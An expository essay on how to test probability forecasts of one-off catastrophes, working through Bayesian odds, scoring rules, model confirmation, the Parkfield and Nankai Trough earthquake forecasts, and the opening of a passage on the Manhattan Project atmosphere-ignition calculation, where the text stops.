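# Testing forecasts of a one-off catastrophe or transformation when its mechanism is unknown

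## What it takes to test a forecast of one event

A single-event forecast is a probability, date or size given for one particular event rather than for a class of recurring events. Weather forecasters announce a 30% chance of rain many times a year, so anyone can check those forecasts by counting how often it then rained. People also state probabilities for nuclear war, the collapse of an ice sheet and human extinction, but nobody can check those forecasts this way.

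Suppose that in October 1962, with Soviet missiles in Cuba, one analyst had put the probability of nuclear war within the month at 20% and another had put it at 1%. No war came. This outcome favors the second analyst only slightly, because the first also thought peace was four times as likely as war. Neither analyst could have described how the war would begin. The mechanism of a forecast event is the causal route that would lead to it, which in 1962 might have included a deliberate strike, an accident or a misread radar screen. The key step is the link in that route that the forecast depends on most and that has no direct data. In this case it was the decision to fire a first nuclear weapon at another nuclear power, which nobody had ever made.

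People do hold comparative probabilities about unique events, even though some conclude that such numbers mean nothing. When readers of an economics blog objected that nobody can assign a probability to a unique event, Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019) asked whether they really thought nuclear war was no more probable during the Cuban crisis than just after it, when the two sides had a hotline and a partial test ban. Few would say yes. That doesn't show that any particular figure is right. A test of a figure is an observation that the forecast, or the model behind it, makes more or less probable than a rival does. The event itself need not happen, but an observation that both rivals make equally probable tests neither of them, however dramatic it is.

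### What an outcome does to the odds

A probability strictly between 0 and 1 leaves room for both outcomes. Whoever gives a catastrophe 1% has allowed that it may happen, and whoever gives it 99% has allowed that it may not. Only a forecast of exactly 0 or exactly 1 can clash with a single outcome. What the outcome does instead is shift the odds between rival forecasts:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

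or, for forecasters A and B and an observation E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if A is right, divided by its probability if B is right.

Suppose forecaster A gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe within 50 years and forecaster B gives 20%, and both assume that the chance is the same each year until it happens. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.99^(10/50), or 0.998, under A's forecast and 0.80^(10/50), or 0.956, under B's. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.04, so if ten years pass without a catastrophe, a reader who began undecided between the two forecasts would give A's about a 51% chance of being right.

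| Observation | Probability if A is right | Probability if B is right | Ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet years | 0.998 | 0.956 | 1.04 |
| Fifty quiet years | 0.990 | 0.800 | 1.24 |
| Catastrophe within fifty years | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.05 |
| Ten quiet years, both expecting danger only past a threshold not yet crossed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even the full half-century without a catastrophe would raise an undecided reader's confidence in A only to 55%. At this rate, reaching a ratio of ten to one in A's favour would take about 540 quiet years. The catastrophe itself would be strong evidence for B, favouring it by twenty to one, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

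A long record of safety, as in the last row, bears on a forecast only through the hazard that the forecaster expected during that record. If both forecasters think that the danger begins only at some threshold (a temperature, a level of technology) and the world has not reached it, both gave the quiet years a probability of 1, so those years don't help show which of them is right. If only B believes in the threshold and A assumes a constant hazard, the quiet years slightly favour B, who gave them a probability of 1, while A gave them 0.998. Anyone who cites the record to refute an alarming forecast has to show first that the forecast implied danger in those years.

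Slides on testing by betting from the Royal Statistical Society (2020) equate a likelihood ratio with a betting score, which makes its size easier to grasp. A gambler who bets at A's odds and divides one dollar between the outcomes in proportion to B's probabilities would end up with twenty dollars if a catastrophe happens within 50 years and 81 cents if none does.

### Scores, and why one is not enough

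A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability* that the verification of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people couldn't agree on how to measure a forecast's quality. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If fifty years pass without a catastrophe, A's forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and B's forecast of 20% scores 0.04. If a catastrophe happens, A scores 0.98 and B scores 0.64.

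Another common version adds up the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every score. Marginal Revolution quotes an example in which a forecaster gives Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of remaining president of Syria. The two-term formula in that passage gives a score of 0.32 if he stays and 0.72 if he falls, although the passage prints the one-term values, 0.16 and 0.36.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. If fifty years pass without a catastrophe, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.22; if a catastrophe happens, A scores 4.6 and B scores 1.6. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, which means that a forecaster expects to score best by stating what they actually believe. The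 two scores differ most on rare events. If the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% and one who gave it 0.01% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who gave zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score.

Under either formula, the score on a single forecast is weak evidence of skill. Suppose B is exactly right and the true chance is 20%. B's expected Brier score is then 0.160 and A's is 0.196, so B would score better over many such questions. On this one question, however, A has an 80% chance of beating B, because A scores better if nothing happens. Someone who answered "zero" to every question about catastrophes would beat them both until one occurred, and for events this rare, identifying such a forecaster takes a great many scored forecasts.

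### What else is open to a test

An observer can test four things: the outcome, the parts of the model behind the forecast, what the hypothesis implies about the present, and the forecaster's record.

Taking more measurements of the same outcome does not provide more tests of a forecast. Allen et al., in *Model error in weather and climate forecasting*, point out that a forecast that gets the rate of warming to 2020 wrong will probably still have it wrong in 2050, and that one that underestimates the temperature of an extreme El Niño will probably underestimate its rainfall too. Climate change or a once-a-century storm therefore provides, in effect, only one chance to verify a forecast, however many quantities are measured. They add that different physics may govern events of different magnitude, so a model that forecasts ordinary weather well may not forecast extremes well.

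When there are too few outcomes to test a whole forecast, researchers can test its parts. A national seismic hazard model, which estimates how strongly the ground will shake over the next 50 years or so, combines a forecast of where and how often faults rupture with a model of how the shaking spreads. Any one place has few records of strong shaking, but catalogues of past earthquakes are long, so seismologists often test the rupture forecast by itself. Marzocchi (2024), in *Some thoughts on the testing phase of seismic hazard models*, explains that a poor fit to past earthquakes casts serious doubt on the whole model, but that even with a good fit the hazard estimate may be wrong because the shaking model is wrong. He also warns that modellers usually test a model against the same data they used to build it, which may make it look more accurate than it is by an amount nobody can measure.

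The same asymmetry afflicts any chain of steps. Confidence in four links out of five, however well earned, puts no floor under the fifth.

It is often most productive to test what a hypothesis implies about the present, because such tests need not wait for the event. Suppose B's hypothesis gives a 90% probability that some precursor, an observable event that should come before the catastrophe, will appear this decade, while A's gives it 30%. If the precursor appears, the odds move threefold towards B, and it would take about 260 years without the catastrophe to move them back. *Probabilistic empiricism* borrows a standard for such tests from the philosopher Deborah Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos, that data support a hypothesis to the extent that it would very probably have fared worse had it been false. A precursor fails that standard if it would have appeared anyway or if A and B agree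 about it. If they expect the same early steps and disagree only about the key step, the early steps can all happen on schedule without changing the odds between the two hypotheses.

It is still possible to test the forecaster. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, answers the objection about uniqueness by grouping events that clever people call unique and scoring forecasts across the group. According to Marginal Revolution, the best forecasters are fairly well calibrated on hundreds of such events, meaning that about a fifth of the things they give a 20% chance happen. Much of the evidence comes from tournaments that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts about topics such as pandemics, changes of leader and international negotiations.

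This is good evidence that "unique" is often too strong a word. How far it supports the same people's forecasts of a catastrophe depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a frequency for the new one. A question about who will be the next president of Russia resembles earlier questions about elections. To estimate the chance of nuclear war in 1962, one might have looked at crises between great powers, many of which had ended in war, or at crises between nuclear-armed states, none of which had ended in nuclear war. The two classes give very different frequencies, and with the second, one must also decide what to infer from a count of zero. A forecaster's record can show skill at choosing reference classes where good ones exist, but it is much weaker evidence about how well they will forecast an event that may not have one.

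### Confirmation without verification

Most forecasts of this kind rest on a model, and their defenders tend to call the model "verified" or "validated". In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They had in mind cases such as Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, whose planners needed to know how groundwater would behave in the far future.

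Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz hold that a statement can be verified, or shown to be true, only in a closed system, where every component is fixed and known. In their example, a person says that if it rains tomorrow she will stay at home and revise a paper. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false, because it left out a circumstance nobody had thought to mention. Models of nature are always open in this way. A groundwater model needs the permeability of rock at every point, but geologists have measured it at only a few. The model also averages over pores and cracks that are smaller than its grid. Even the measurements depend on assumptions about the instruments.

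Oreskes and colleagues derive two difficulties from this. When a model disagrees with observation, the fault may lie in the main hypothesis or in any of the auxiliary assumptions needed to run the model. The problem is worse when the model agrees, because quite different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel unnoticed. Inferring that a model is true because it agrees with observation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, if an author plans to stay home and work on her paper when it rains, finding her there doesn't prove that it is raining.

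They also describe how, in practice, modellers tune a model to one half of the data, check it against the other half, find that it doesn't fit and tune it again, which turns the check into more tuning. Even a good fit to past data gives little assurance that a forecast will be accurate. In a review of five studies that compared the forecasts of groundwater models with what later happened, no model had predicted the future accurately, either because the modellers had misconceived the system or because conditions had changed in ways they hadn't anticipated. Five is a small number, but these models had fitted the historical data and their forecasts could be checked within a working lifetime.

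On this account, a model can still be confirmed, but only partially and by degrees. The more numerous and varied the observations that agree with a model, the more probable it is that its basic conception is sound. This closely fits the arithmetic of odds, in which a confirming observation raises a model's odds against rivals that made the observation less probable, but not against a rival that fits equally well. On this view, models are chiefly useful as guides to further study, since running one with different assumptions shows which quantities matter most and where data are most needed.

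The argument is sound, I think one must say, but it proves so much that it cannot sort good forecasts from bad.

People use bridges even though no engineer has ever verified a model of one by this standard. Engineers can correct their models against a long record of bridges that stood or fell. Hydrologists have since tried to make it practical to reject models of open systems by setting limits of acceptability in advance and discarding any model whose output falls outside them. *Towards a methodology for testing models as hypotheses in the inexact sciences* acknowledges that these limits are hard to set, because errors in the input data pass through the model and affect its output in ways that seldom repeat.

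### Finding an error that lies outside the model

A model may have a wrong value for something it contains, or it may have a structural model error, which is an error in what it contains, such as a missing process. Modellers can deal with wrong values by running the model many times with different ones, but more runs won't add a missing process. Statistics Views' *Uncertainty, Statistical Science, and Black Swans* notes that a statistical model may give a probability of zero to events nobody has thought of. According to *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015), an imperfect model will almost certainly give unreliable probabilities, and model error often leads to an underestimate for improbable events, which are the kind at issue here.

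Likelihood ratios don't expose such an error, because they only compare the forecasts with each other. If A and B have both missed the route by which the catastrophe would come, the ratio still favours one of them. *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (Marzocchi and Jordan, 2014) describes how to reject a model without having a better one. It separates three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory variability is the randomness of the events themselves. Epistemic uncertainty is what the modellers know they don't know, and they express it by spreading their belief over several estimates. Ontological error is a mistake in the overall description of the other two, and its most obvious source is a missing process.

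Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan (2021), in *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting*, illustrate the method with volcanic ash. The tester picks a site and a load of ash, then writes 1 for each year when the ashfall exceeds that load and 0 for each year when it doesn't. The tester judges the sequence exchangeable, meaning that reordering the years wouldn't change its probability. Bruno de Finetti's theorem then lets the tester treat the years as independent draws with a single fixed but unknown frequency. The modellers supply a probability distribution for that frequency by combining several models, weighted by expert judgment. The hypothesis under test is that the true frequency is a draw from this distribution. The tester rejects the hypothesis if the data are too improbable under it.

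Suppose the modellers' distribution for the annual probability of an exceedance lies entirely between 1% and 3%, and a century of records contains nine exceedances. Even at 3% a year, the chance of nine or more is only about 0.3%. The tester can conclude that something is wrong with the model without knowing what it is.

The sequence has to come from outside the model. Marzocchi and Jordan call it the experimental concept, and it determines which frequency the test concerns. A tester could instead sort the ash record by season, since winter and summer winds blow in different directions, and would then have two sequences with two frequencies. The volcano is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the tester's judgment about which observations are alike.

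Economists who study the testing of experts have reached a similar requirement. In *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) describe a tester, Alice, and a self-declared expert, Bob. If Alice assumes nothing about how the data are generated, Bob can pass her test by choosing his forecasts strategically, even if he knows nothing. If both accept beforehand that the process generating the data is exchangeable, Alice can construct a test that an informed expert will probably pass and that no bluffing strategy is sure to pass.

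A significance test of a forecast of a unique event has only one outcome to work with. Suppose a model gave the event a 1% probability and the event happens. Under the model, a result that extreme had a probability of 0.01, so a tester using the usual 5% level rejects the model. If the event doesn't happen, the tester can't reject the model. If the model gave the event 20%, the tester can't reject it whether or not the event happens. The test can therefore reject a single forecast only if the forecast was close to certain and the outcome went against it, such as a forecast of 1% for a catastrophe that has already happened, or 99% for one that didn't happen in the forecast period.

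To do better, the tester needs more entries. Seismologists get them by counting many sites over the same few years instead of waiting longer at one site. That works if the sites are independent, but places around one volcano are not, because a single eruption can bury them together. Volcanologists can instead pool eruptions of similar volcanoes elsewhere. These are analogues, observed events that resemble part of the forecast event and stand in for it. Marzocchi and colleagues require a proper experimental concept, a complete statement of the model's uncertainty and enough independent data, and in 2021 they knew of no case in their field that met all three conditions. Their example is Campi Flegrei, the volcanic field beside Naples, where eruptions are too rare to validate a model within a human time frame.

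Pooling also requires judging the analogues exchangeable with the event in question, and a critic of the forecast can dispute that judgment. Marzocchi and Jordan (2018), in *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models*, hold that such judgments can be tested too. Testers can certainly check whether a dozen volcanoes behave like one another, but to check whether a thirteenth behaves like the dozen, they need eruptions of the thirteenth. For an event with no predecessor, there are no earlier occurrences to observe. Testers can then pool only observations of the steps in the mechanism that recur, and the key step, by definition, does not.

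## Parkfield and Nankai: two earthquake forecasts

Large earthquakes recur on the same stretches of fault, so forecasters can use earlier ones to predict the next. But the date of an earthquake depends on the state of the fault several kilometres down, which nobody has observed just before the fault gives way. Seismologists instead use a rule that links each earthquake to the one before. At Parkfield in California, such a rule led to a forecast that was precise enough to test, and it was wrong. For the Nankai Trough off southwestern Japan, two rules lead to different forecasts, and the Japanese government now publishes both.

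### The Parkfield timetable

Parkfield is a settlement on the San Andreas fault. Northwest of it, the two sides of the fault creep steadily past each other, while to the southeast the fault stays locked except in great earthquakes, most recently in 1857. The stretch in between, about 25 km long, has broken every few decades in earthquakes of about magnitude 6. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, treated these as characteristic earthquakes, meaning repeats that share a mechanism, magnitude, rupture length and location, and in some cases the rupture's starting point and direction.

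The best evidence came from the last two earthquakes, in 1934 and 1966. In both years, a magnitude 5.1 foreshock struck 17 minutes before the main shock, and Bakun and McEvilly had already shown that the two sequences were closely similar. Seismograms from three continents suggested that the shocks of 1922, 1934 and 1966 were equal in size to within 10 or 20%. The only evidence for 1881 and 1901 was reports of shaking and cracks in the ground, and the 1857 entry referred to two foreshocks of that year's great earthquake, which probably began near Parkfield.

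| Number | Year of shock | Years since the last | Year on Bakun and Lindh's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1857 | – | 1858 |
| 2 | 1881 | 24 | 1880 |
| 3 | 1901 | 20 | 1901 |
| 4 | 1922 | 21 | 1923 |
| 5 | 1934 | 12 | 1945 |
| 6 | 1966 | 32 | 1966 |
| 7 | forecast | | 1988 |

The line was based on a simple physical model in which plate motion loads the fault at a constant rate, the fault breaks when the stress reaches a fixed limit, and each earthquake lowers the stress by the same amount. Earthquakes should then recur at regular intervals. The 1934 earthquake came a decade early, but the 1966 earthquake came on schedule, 44 years, or two average intervals, after the one in 1922. Bakun and Lindh concluded that a magnitude 5.0 foreshock had triggered the 1934 earthquake early, 55 hours after the foreshock struck. Their model allowed earthquakes to come early in this way but never late.

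They therefore counted 1934 as the fifth shock but left its date out when they fitted the line:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × n

where n is the number of the shock. The seventh fell in 1988.0, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years either side, and so they expected it before 1993. (The interval sat awkwardly with the physics, which allowed no lateness at all.)

This precision came almost entirely from the decision about 1934. The same regression on all six dates gives 1983, plus or minus about 17 years. Bakun and Lindh also reported a mean time between shocks of 21.9 years, plus or minus 3.1, but the 3.1 is the uncertainty in the average of five intervals. The intervals themselves vary around that average by about seven years. There was some reason to treat 1934 as an exception because, as far as anyone could tell, it was the only one with that early foreshock. But similar shocks nearby in 1956 and 1975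 had triggered nothing, and Bakun and Lindh acknowledged that they couldn't explain why the trigger had worked only once.

They were franker about the 95% in a note at the end of the paper than in the text. They called the significance of the interval "extremely limited" because it rested on so few data and on an assumption of normally distributed errors that didn't seem to hold. They also reported a different analysis, which gave a 67% chance of a characteristic earthquake by the spring of 1993, compared with the 31% expected if such earthquakes came at random at the same average rate.

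The 95% figure was the part of the forecast that spread most widely. According to Michael and Langbein (1993), in *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, the forecast was the first earthquake prediction approved by the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), which reviews predictions for the US government. The director of the US Geological Survey wrote to the governor of California, and the survey and the state each contributed a million dollars to begin installing instruments across the area.

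### The empty window and the earthquake of 2004

The window closed without the expected earthquake. The one serious alarm came in October 1992, when a shock of about magnitude 4.7 struck near where earlier ruptures had started. The survey issued its highest alert, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours, but no such earthquake followed.

The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0. According to the California Integrated Seismic Network's *Comparison with the forecast*, it broke the same section of the fault as its predecessors and was about as large. But it began at the southeastern end and ran northwest, the reverse of the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, and no foreshock above magnitude 0 preceded it. The instruments, by then among the densest networks on any fault, detected no other obvious precursor.

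That absence was itself a result, because Bakun and Lindh had designed the experiment partly to choose between two accounts of how an earthquake starts. In the first, a crack begins at a strong point in the fault and spreads, with no particular reason to expect slow movement beforehand. The second, which comes from laboratory experiments on rock, requires some slow slip first. They could support the second account with an irrigation pipe across the fault that broke nine hours before the 1966 earthquake, and with fresh cracks found 12 days before it. The quiet before the 2004 earthquake counts against slow slip large enough to break a pipe, but much less against slow slip in general, since theoretical work had already shown that the instruments at Parkfield would miss it in some scenarios.

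The empty window is easier to score. The forecast left a 5% chance that it would stay empty. If earthquakes strike Parkfield at random, on average once in 21.9 years, the chance of none in the 8.2 years to the spring of 1993 is

e^(−8.2/21.9) = 0.69

The silence therefore favoured randomness over the forecast by 0.69 to 0.05, or about 14 to 1. A reader who had thought the two equally likely in 1985 should have given the forecast about a 7% chance of being right in 1993. (Read strictly, an interval centred on 1988 leaves only half of the 5% for dates after its end, which would double the ratio.)

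If we use the 67% in Bakun and Lindh's note instead, the chance of an empty window was 33% and the ratio drops to about 2 to 1, so the same reader would still give their forecast about one chance in three. The paper therefore contained two forecasts of the same earthquake. Only the first could have impressed anyone by succeeding, and eight years without the earthquake were strong evidence against it but hardly any against the second.

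### What failed at Parkfield

A defender of the forecast can reply that outcomes with a 5% chance do happen, and that this was one of them. An earthquake of the right size also struck in the right place eventually, and it might count as the predicted one, more than eleven years late. CISN held that it was not late at all by current models. Seismologists measure the irregularity of a series by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean, which gives 0 for perfectly regular intervals and about 1 for random events. Most series of characteristic earthquakes fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and CISN put the seven Parkfield shocks at 0.44.

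Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argued that the 2004 earthquake did not satisfy the prediction because it differed in character as well as in date, and that a simple null hypothesis would have led one to expect it anyway. They also thought the prediction was too vague to meet the accepted definition of one, because an earthquake occurring by chance had a reasonable probability of matching its general description. They suspected the data too, because a seismologist who searches many faults for a regular series will find some that are regular by chance, and those may not stay regular. The two intervals at Parkfield after 1934, of 32 and 38 years, are the longest in the series.

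Evidence unrelated to the earthquake's timing counted more heavily against the model. When the forecast window was about to close, NEPEC appointed a working group to review the experiment. The group reported in *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993) that ground surveys had shown measurably different amounts of movement in the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, which had seemed identical. This contradicted the assumption that every shock releases the same stress. Researchers had also found ten forgotten earthquakes above magnitude 5.5 within 100 km of Parkfield, which made it less certain that all the early shocks had broken the same patch of fault. The group concluded that the model was too simple, and that it had allowed Bakun and Lindh to set the 1934 earthquake aside and arrive at such a narrow window.

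The evidence therefore refuted the recurrence model itself, at least in the form with a fixed limit, equal releases and no late shocks. The stated precision had no other support, so it was refuted too. Anyone who keeps the model and attributes the error in the date to bad luck also has to explain away the surveys.

The Working Group also said that Bakun and Lindh should have included the probability that their assumptions were wrong. Their model gave a 5% chance of no earthquake in the window, and random occurrence gave 69%. If they had weighted the two equally, the chance would have been 37%, which is close to the figure in their own note, and the public would have received a much less confident forecast. The group settled on a chance of about 10% a year from then on, close to most newer estimates. At that rate, the chance of waiting until September 2004 or longer was about 29%, so the earthquake's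 date was consistent with the new estimate.

The record is still consistent with a weaker claim, that earthquakes of about magnitude 6 recur on this stretch every few decades, more regularly than they would by chance. Six intervals are few to judge regularity by, however. Jackson and Kagan's most lasting objection is to claims of this kind. They argue that the original characteristic model has failed comprehensive tests, and that its successors are harder to prove wrong because they let neighbouring segments interact and have more adjustable quantities. At Parkfield, a mean interval of 25 years and an irregularity of 0.44 would give a 95% window for the next shock from about 2014 to the middle of the 2050s. That window is an honest forecast, but it ends so late that almost nobody now working on the fault will see it fail.

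### Uplift at Murotsu

The Nankai Trough runs about 700 km along the Pacific coast of Japan, where the Philippine Sea plate slides under the country at a few centimetres a year. It has produced at least nine great earthquakes since 684, the latest in 1944 and 1946, which seismologists count as one episode. Until 2011, official forecasts assumed that much the same earthquake recurred there at regular intervals. In March of that year, northeastern Japan was struck by an earthquake far larger than the government's evaluations had allowed for, and the committee responsible for the forecasts dropped that assumption for Nankai too.

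It kept a different rule, the time-predictable model, which Shimazaki and Nakata had proposed in 1980. This model shares two of the assumptions made at Parkfield, steady loading and a fixed limit, but lets earthquakes release different amounts of strain. After a large release the fault has further to go before it reaches the limit again, so the wait is longer:

wait until the next earthquake = slip in the last one ÷ rate of loading

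Bakun and Lindh had considered the same rule for Parkfield and found that it didn't fit. As far as they could tell, the fault had slipped about equally in 1922 and 1934, yet the next earthquake came 12 years after the first and 32 years after the second.

The evidence for Nankai comes from Murotsu, a port on the island of Shikoku. The land there rises in each great earthquake, and the model uses the uplift to measure the slip. In the government's revised long-term evaluation, *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）* (2025), the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion compares the uplifts it used to rely on with new estimates.

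| Earthquake | Earlier figure for uplift | Revised mean and standard deviation | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1707 | 1.8 m | 1.83 ± 0.51 m | 147 |
| 1854 | 1.2 m | 1.13 ± 0.52 m | 91 |
| 1946 | 1.15 m | 1.02 ± 0.06 m | not yet known |

On the earlier figures, the wait for the next earthquake was 82 years per metre of uplift after 1707 and 76 years per metre after 1854. These ratios are close, and applying the rule to the 1946 earthquake gave a wait of about 88 years, or until 2034. But the record contains only two completed waits. One is needed to set the ratio, so only the other can test the model.

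The test also depends on what people in the eighteenth century wrote about the depth of a harbour. The main source for 1707 is a set of papers from the Kubono family, who served as the port's officers. Two kinds of measuring pole were in use, and nobody knows which the surveyors had. The uplift was 1.7 to 1.9 m if they had one kind and 1.4 to 1.5 m if they had the other. The later of the two depths used to calculate the uplift dates from about 50 years after the earthquake, so harbour works or slow ground movement may have altered it. A second source, apparently based on hearsay, gives an uplift of seven or eight shaku (2.1 to 2.4 m). For 1854 the sources give "four" and "three or four" shaku with no indication of error, and the committee used the largest error from 1707.

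These doubts are large enough to remove the agreement between 1707 and 1854. If the port rose by 1.4 m in 1707, the wait for the next earthquake was 105 years per metre of uplift, and if it rose by 2.4 m, only 61. The committee had no grounds for preferring one reading to another, so it weighted them all equally. The average was almost the same as the earlier figure, with a margin of half a metre on either side.

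One test of the model does not require another earthquake. If each uplift measures the strain released, the port should sink again between earthquakes as strain builds up, and the history of uplifts and waits implies a rate of about 11 mm a year. Surveys show it sinking by 5 to 7 mm a year. At that rate, the port would take roughly 150 to 200 years to lose the metre it gained in 1946. The committee points out that the surveys cover only recent decades and that slow flow of rock at depth can also move the ground, so the rate may have been different earlier in the cycle. Even so, the result is evidence against the model as it stands, and more years of surveying can strengthen or weaken that evidence.

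Other evidence is mixed. Small earthquakes that repeat on the same patch of fault don't seem to follow the rule. One study found that the rule fails at Nankai when the series goes back to 684, while another found that it holds without the 1605 earthquake. A simulation has produced time-predictable behaviour by a different mechanism. It is also doubtful that one port can represent 700 km of trench, because successive earthquakes have broken different parts of it.

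### Two probabilities for one earthquake

Before the revision, the published chance of a great Nankai earthquake within 30 years was about 80%, based on the time-predictable model alone. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), a summary that accompanied the new evaluation, explains why. In 2013 the committee calculated a 60 to 70% chance from the uplifts and a 10 to 30% chance from the dates alone. It couldn't say which method was better, but it kept the first for its main text because the previous edition had used it. It left the second in the explanatory notes, where nobody updated it. Experts and members of parliament later asked why it had handled the two results this way.

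On 26 September 2025 the committee put both in the main text. Both now start from the Brownian passage time distribution, which describes a stress that climbs steadily towards a limit while random disturbances push it up and down. The density of the waiting time t is

f(t) = √(μ / 2πα²t³) × exp(−(t − μ)² / 2α²μt)

where μ is the mean wait and α its irregularity, the same ratio that CISN calculated for Parkfield. The simpler model estimates μ and α from the dates of the earthquakes since 1361, the period for which the committee thinks the record complete. It obtains a mean wait of 117 years and an irregularity of 0.20. By 1 January 2025, 79 years had passed since the last episode, and the chance of an earthquake in the next 30 was 20 to 50%.

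The other model adds the uplift u from the last earthquake. It sets

μ = βu and α² = (β/u)γ²

where β is the number of years the port takes to sink by one unit of length and γ measures the disturbances. This slip-size-dependent model replaces the old time-predictable calculation, which had taken its mean wait from a model where earthquakes vary in size and put it into a formula that assumes they don't. It gives a mean wait of 96 years, an irregularity of 0.17 and a 30-year chance of 60 to 90% or more.

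With only three uplifts to go on, the second model relies on its priors. The committee took the possible range of sinking rates, 5 to 18 mm a year, from surveys and theory, but centred the prior at about 10.5 mm a year, where the model best fitted the earthquake data. This is a respectable statistical procedure, but it uses the same few earthquakes to help choose the prior and then to update it. It also puts the centre well above the rate surveyors now measure.

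Each range is a 70% credible interval, meaning the committee thinks there is a 70% chance that the true figure lies inside it if the model is right. Neither range allows for the model being wrong, the same omission the NEPEC Working Group had criticised at Parkfield. Publishing the two ranges together partly makes up for this, because readers can see how much the estimate changes when the model does.

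The 30-year chance changes about as much when the data change. The earthquake of 1605 raised a large tsunami but shook the ground only weakly, and it may have happened somewhere else. The committee included it as part of the natural variety of Nankai earthquakes. Without it, the mean wait in the simpler model rises to 151 years and the 30-year chance falls to between 4 and 30%. As with the shock of 1934, much of the result depends on a judgement about whether one irregular event belongs in the data, but in this case the committee published both calculations.

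It left the models unranked because earthquakes vary so much that validating either model would take a very large amount of data, and because both simplify the physics drastically. A simple calculation supports the point about data. The central estimate for the 30 years is about 70% under the slip-dependent model and about 40% under the simpler one. An earthquake by 2055 would therefore shift the odds towards the slip-dependent model by a factor of 1.75 (70/40), and the absence of one would shift them towards the simpler model by a factor of 2 (60/30). The trough allows one such trial in each earthquake cycle, and reaching odds of ten to one would take about a dozen trials on average, or well over a thousand years. Using the exact dates of the earthquakes would shorten this somewhat, but better surveys of how fast the coast is sinking would probably help more.

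Japan ranks such earthquakes by their 30-year probability, and the highest rank, Rank III, starts at 26%. The committee put both results in Rank III, although the lower range starts at 20%. It strongly recommended that local governments give residents the rank rather than a number. If they need a number, it advised them to stress the higher one, on the principle "act when in doubt".

This rule selects a figure based on the consequences of being wrong rather than on which model has the better evidence. The committee said explicitly that the order of the figures implies no ranking. But a resident who hears only "60 to 90% or more" will take it for the scientists' best estimate, as happened with the 80%, and the advice does little to prevent this. The summary adds that the higher range includes the old 80% and so leaves existing disaster plans intact. That has no bearing on how likely the earthquake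 is, though it may well matter to the people who drew up the plans.

*Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), warns against combining the two ranges into "20 to 90% or more", since each holds only under its own model. Someone who thought the models equally credible could average the central estimates and get about 55%, but the committee did not assign odds to the models. Both ranges are as of 1 January 2025. The committee plans to update them every year, and they will tend to rise as long as no megaquake occurs.

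The committee did not calculate a probability by either method for the largest earthquake it considers possible, a shock of about magnitude 9 that breaks the whole trough at once. It has found no sign of one in about 1,400 years of written records or about 5,000 years of geological traces. It judged such earthquakes to be at least ten times less frequent than the ordinary great ones, based on how earthquakes become rarer with size, but added that the next earthquake could still be of this kind.

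## Bomb tests and particle colliders: calculations that may omit a reaction

The seismologists at Parkfield and Nankai could start from earlier earthquakes, but physicists had no earlier cases when they asked in the 1940s whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, or sixty years later whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Both groups had to rely on calculation, and both concluded that the disaster would not happen. Each calculation depended on how matter behaves under conditions that no laboratory had produced, and the lasting worry was that the physicists might have left out something that could happen there.

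### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicist Edward Teller suggested as early as 1942 that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). The bomb would heat the surrounding air so much that nuclei in it might fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the burning air might ignite the next layer, and the burning might spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes two reactions that the wartime physicists considered: the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, and the fusion of nitrogen with hydrogen from water vapour. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the most alarmed response, from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, who said it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to take such a chance.

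Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in 1946, the year after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which electrons in the air radiate energy away as X-rays, which escape because air is so transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it.

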